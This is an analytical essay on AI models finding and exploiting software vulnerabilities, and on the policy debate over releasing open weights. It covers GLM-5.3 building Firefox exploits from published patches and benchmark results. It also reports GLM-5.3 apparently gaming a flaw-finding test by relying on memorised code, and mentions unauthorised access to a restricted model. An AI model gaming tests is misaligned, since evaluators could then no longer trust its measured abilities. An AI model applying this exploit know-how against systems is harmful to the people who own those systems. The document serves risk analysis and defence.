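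The most direct test used GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. Epoch AI gave it versions of Firefox and the changes its developers had since made to the public source code. Some of those changes fixed vulnerabilities but hadn't yet reached users. The model identified these fixes, worked out which vulnerabilities they addressed and built attacks that could read any file on a computer whose user opened a malicious web page. It succeeded against all six releases from 17 September to 26 October, at about $1,000 each. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to the Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

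Patching still helped in this case. Every attack needed a previously unknown flaw, in addition to those revealed by the published fixes, to escape the isolated process in which Firefox displays web pages. The model rediscovered the same flaw each time. Epoch AI reported it to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so one update presumably broke all six attacks. The test doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 could find another way out. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, even after Epoch AI spent about $100,000.

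Patches now help attackers more than they used to. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight of the flaws. The model also turned 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, into eight exploits that gave complete control. In 2017, WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. If an attacker now needs two days, an organisation that patches as slowly as WannaCry's victims did is exposed for much longer.

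Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in part of Chrome. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could be due to chance. In another test, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took the model eight hours, required 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40. A fix for a known flaw usually exists, so an exploit like this mainly threatens people who haven't updated, much as EternalBlue did. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people distrusting free competitors, but Epoch AI's results support the same conclusion.

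Other tests suggest more caution about what these models can do. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required many steps, and the model completed three of them at least once. Irregular also asked it to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Remembering the original program presumably makes a planted flaw stand out, but it would help much less with a real flaw, which the remembered version would also contain.

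AISI's network simulations also leave out defenders trying to stop the attack. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps on average. A well-guarded company would probably be even harder to attack, but many of the organisations that WannaCry and NotPetya hit were not well guarded.

Suppose that a program contains 20 flaws a particular model could find, that any one of them is enough for an attack, and that defenders have a 95% chance of fixing each. The chance that they fix them all is

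$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

Repair then has the same difficulty as recall, because missing one flaw can be as bad as missing one copy. But modern browsers and phones require an attacker to combine several flaws. If an attack needs one of the 20 flaws and also one of three others, defenders only have to eliminate one of the two groups. With the same 95% chance for each flaw, the chance that they prevent every complete attack is

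$$1-(1-0.95^{20})(1-0.95^{3})\approx 0.91$$

These numbers are invented, and real flaws are not independent, but the numbers illustrate why layers of protection become more valuable when attackers can find flaws easily. They may also help explain why Epoch AI got into Firefox but not Chrome.

### Whether defenders can find the flaws first

The main reply to the argument from malware is that defenders can use the same models, or better ones, to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. There is good evidence that defenders have begun to do this. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

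Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview. In April it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The company concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", as quoted in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026).

Giving defenders early access to a strong model could work if the number of flaws that model can find is limited. They could then fix most of them before an equally strong open-weight model appeared, leaving it little to find. The RAND study of rediscovery did not settle whether the number is limited, and experience with Firefox hints that it may not be. Six months after Mozilla fixed a large batch of flaws, GLM-5.3 still found a previously unknown way to escape the browser's isolation.

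The defenders' larger problem is installing fixes on machines. According to daily.dev's summary, over 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model in April. Anthropic expected the technology to favour defenders in the long run but acknowledged that attackers might have the advantage during the transition. jyn, a software developer, thinks models can find and fix most of the dangerous flaws in time, but wrote that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes".

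Getting updates installed was the hard part in 2017 too. The argument from defence is therefore persuasive for products that one company can update, such as browsers, phones and large online services, but much weaker for hospitals and household devices.

Withholding weights can also handicap defenders. Saxe complained that most defenders had no access to Mythos while attackers had GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, arguing that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

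### How exploits and models age

Exploits lose value as people update their machines. Models lose value because better ones appear and attackers prefer those, but an old model can still do everything it could when it was released. If it could break into a particular router in 2026, it will still be able to in 2036 unless somebody has patched or replaced the router.

So an old model, like an old exploit, becomes less dangerous mainly as its targets improve. But the model becomes harmless to updated machines only when they contain no flaw it can find and use. Abandoned devices may never reach that point, and an old model could keep finding new flaws in them.

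The faster open-weight models catch up with closed ones, the less time defenders have before everyone has a given ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks. On simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, though AISI treated this comparison as weaker because it used fewer tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has made its own estimates. Its estimate for GLM-5.3 below comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

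| Who measured, and when | What they measured | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, by October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
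| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In hacking, it had narrowed to 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, according to AISI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on Epoch AI's general measure widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. These results are compatible because they cover different abilities and periods. The measured gap also depends on which tests a developer chooses. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about two months behind, while CAISI's, which included private tests, put it eight months behind.

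Models that are only a few months behind can also be much less capable. In July 2026, CAISI scored Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump in ability that it saw in April with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to it, at least on Anthropic's version of ExploitBench.

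These estimates also suggest a limit on the extra harm from a stolen model. If open-weight models catch up within four to eight months, a thief who publishes a closed model's weights mostly gives people earlier access to capabilities they would have got anyway. Nobody was about to publish an equivalent of EternalBlue. But this limit depends on companies continuing to publish strong models, and a few months can be long enough to do great damage, as WannaCry and NotPetya did within 74 days of the EternalBlue leak.

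### Positions on releasing and securing weights

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools make possible. To establish marginal risk, a study has to identify the threat, describe existing risks and defences, show what the model adds, consider new defences and state its assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete by this standard.

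Using this method, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for vulnerabilities to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models for this, and attackers already had tools such as Metasploit. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce.

The judgement about hacking is now out of date. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Kapoor and colleagues said the risk would change as models improved, and assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption has held for Mozilla and the other companies with access to Mythos Preview, but for far fewer small organisations. It still seems right to judge the risk, as Kapoor and colleagues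 did, by what attackers can do with the model that they couldn't do before.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) measures how long withholding a model would delay each kind of attacker. The malware cases support treating attackers separately. Keeping the NSA's tools off the internet would have delayed the criminals behind Adylkuzz, perhaps indefinitely, but not Buckeye or APT31, which had NSA exploits before the Shadow Brokers published any.

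NTIA took a middle position in its 2024 report. It accepted that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed", and that removing safeguards takes much less skill and money than training a new model. But it also saw a wide range of benefits in open models, and recommended that, rather than restrict publication at that time, the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Two years later, Papadatos said that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Lawfare argues that it is too late to confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. It interprets a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as making the same point.

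Researchers who study release decisions have responded by focusing on the period before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which draws on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, describes access as a spectrum from models that only their developer can use to models that are fully published. It argues that checks before release matter more because full publication can't be reversed.

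The RAND Corporation's 2024 report on securing model weights described five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. A company that keeps its weights private may notice a theft because the files are large, but it can't rely on that, since Harold Martin allegedly took as much data from the NSA as 78 copies of GLM-5.3-Flash would contain.

Losing control of access is less serious than losing the weights. In April 2026 a group reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model without permission through one of the company's suppliers. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of their employees probably had access and that a leak was nearly inevitable. The group still had access when the story came out. Anthropic could cut off those users once it had identified them, which would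 be impossible if they had the weights.

Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, giving the model only to selected security partners at first and publishing the weights two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no date for general release. Two weeks gives partners time to find some flaws and write patches, but probably not to get them installed, since even two months wasn't enough in 2017.
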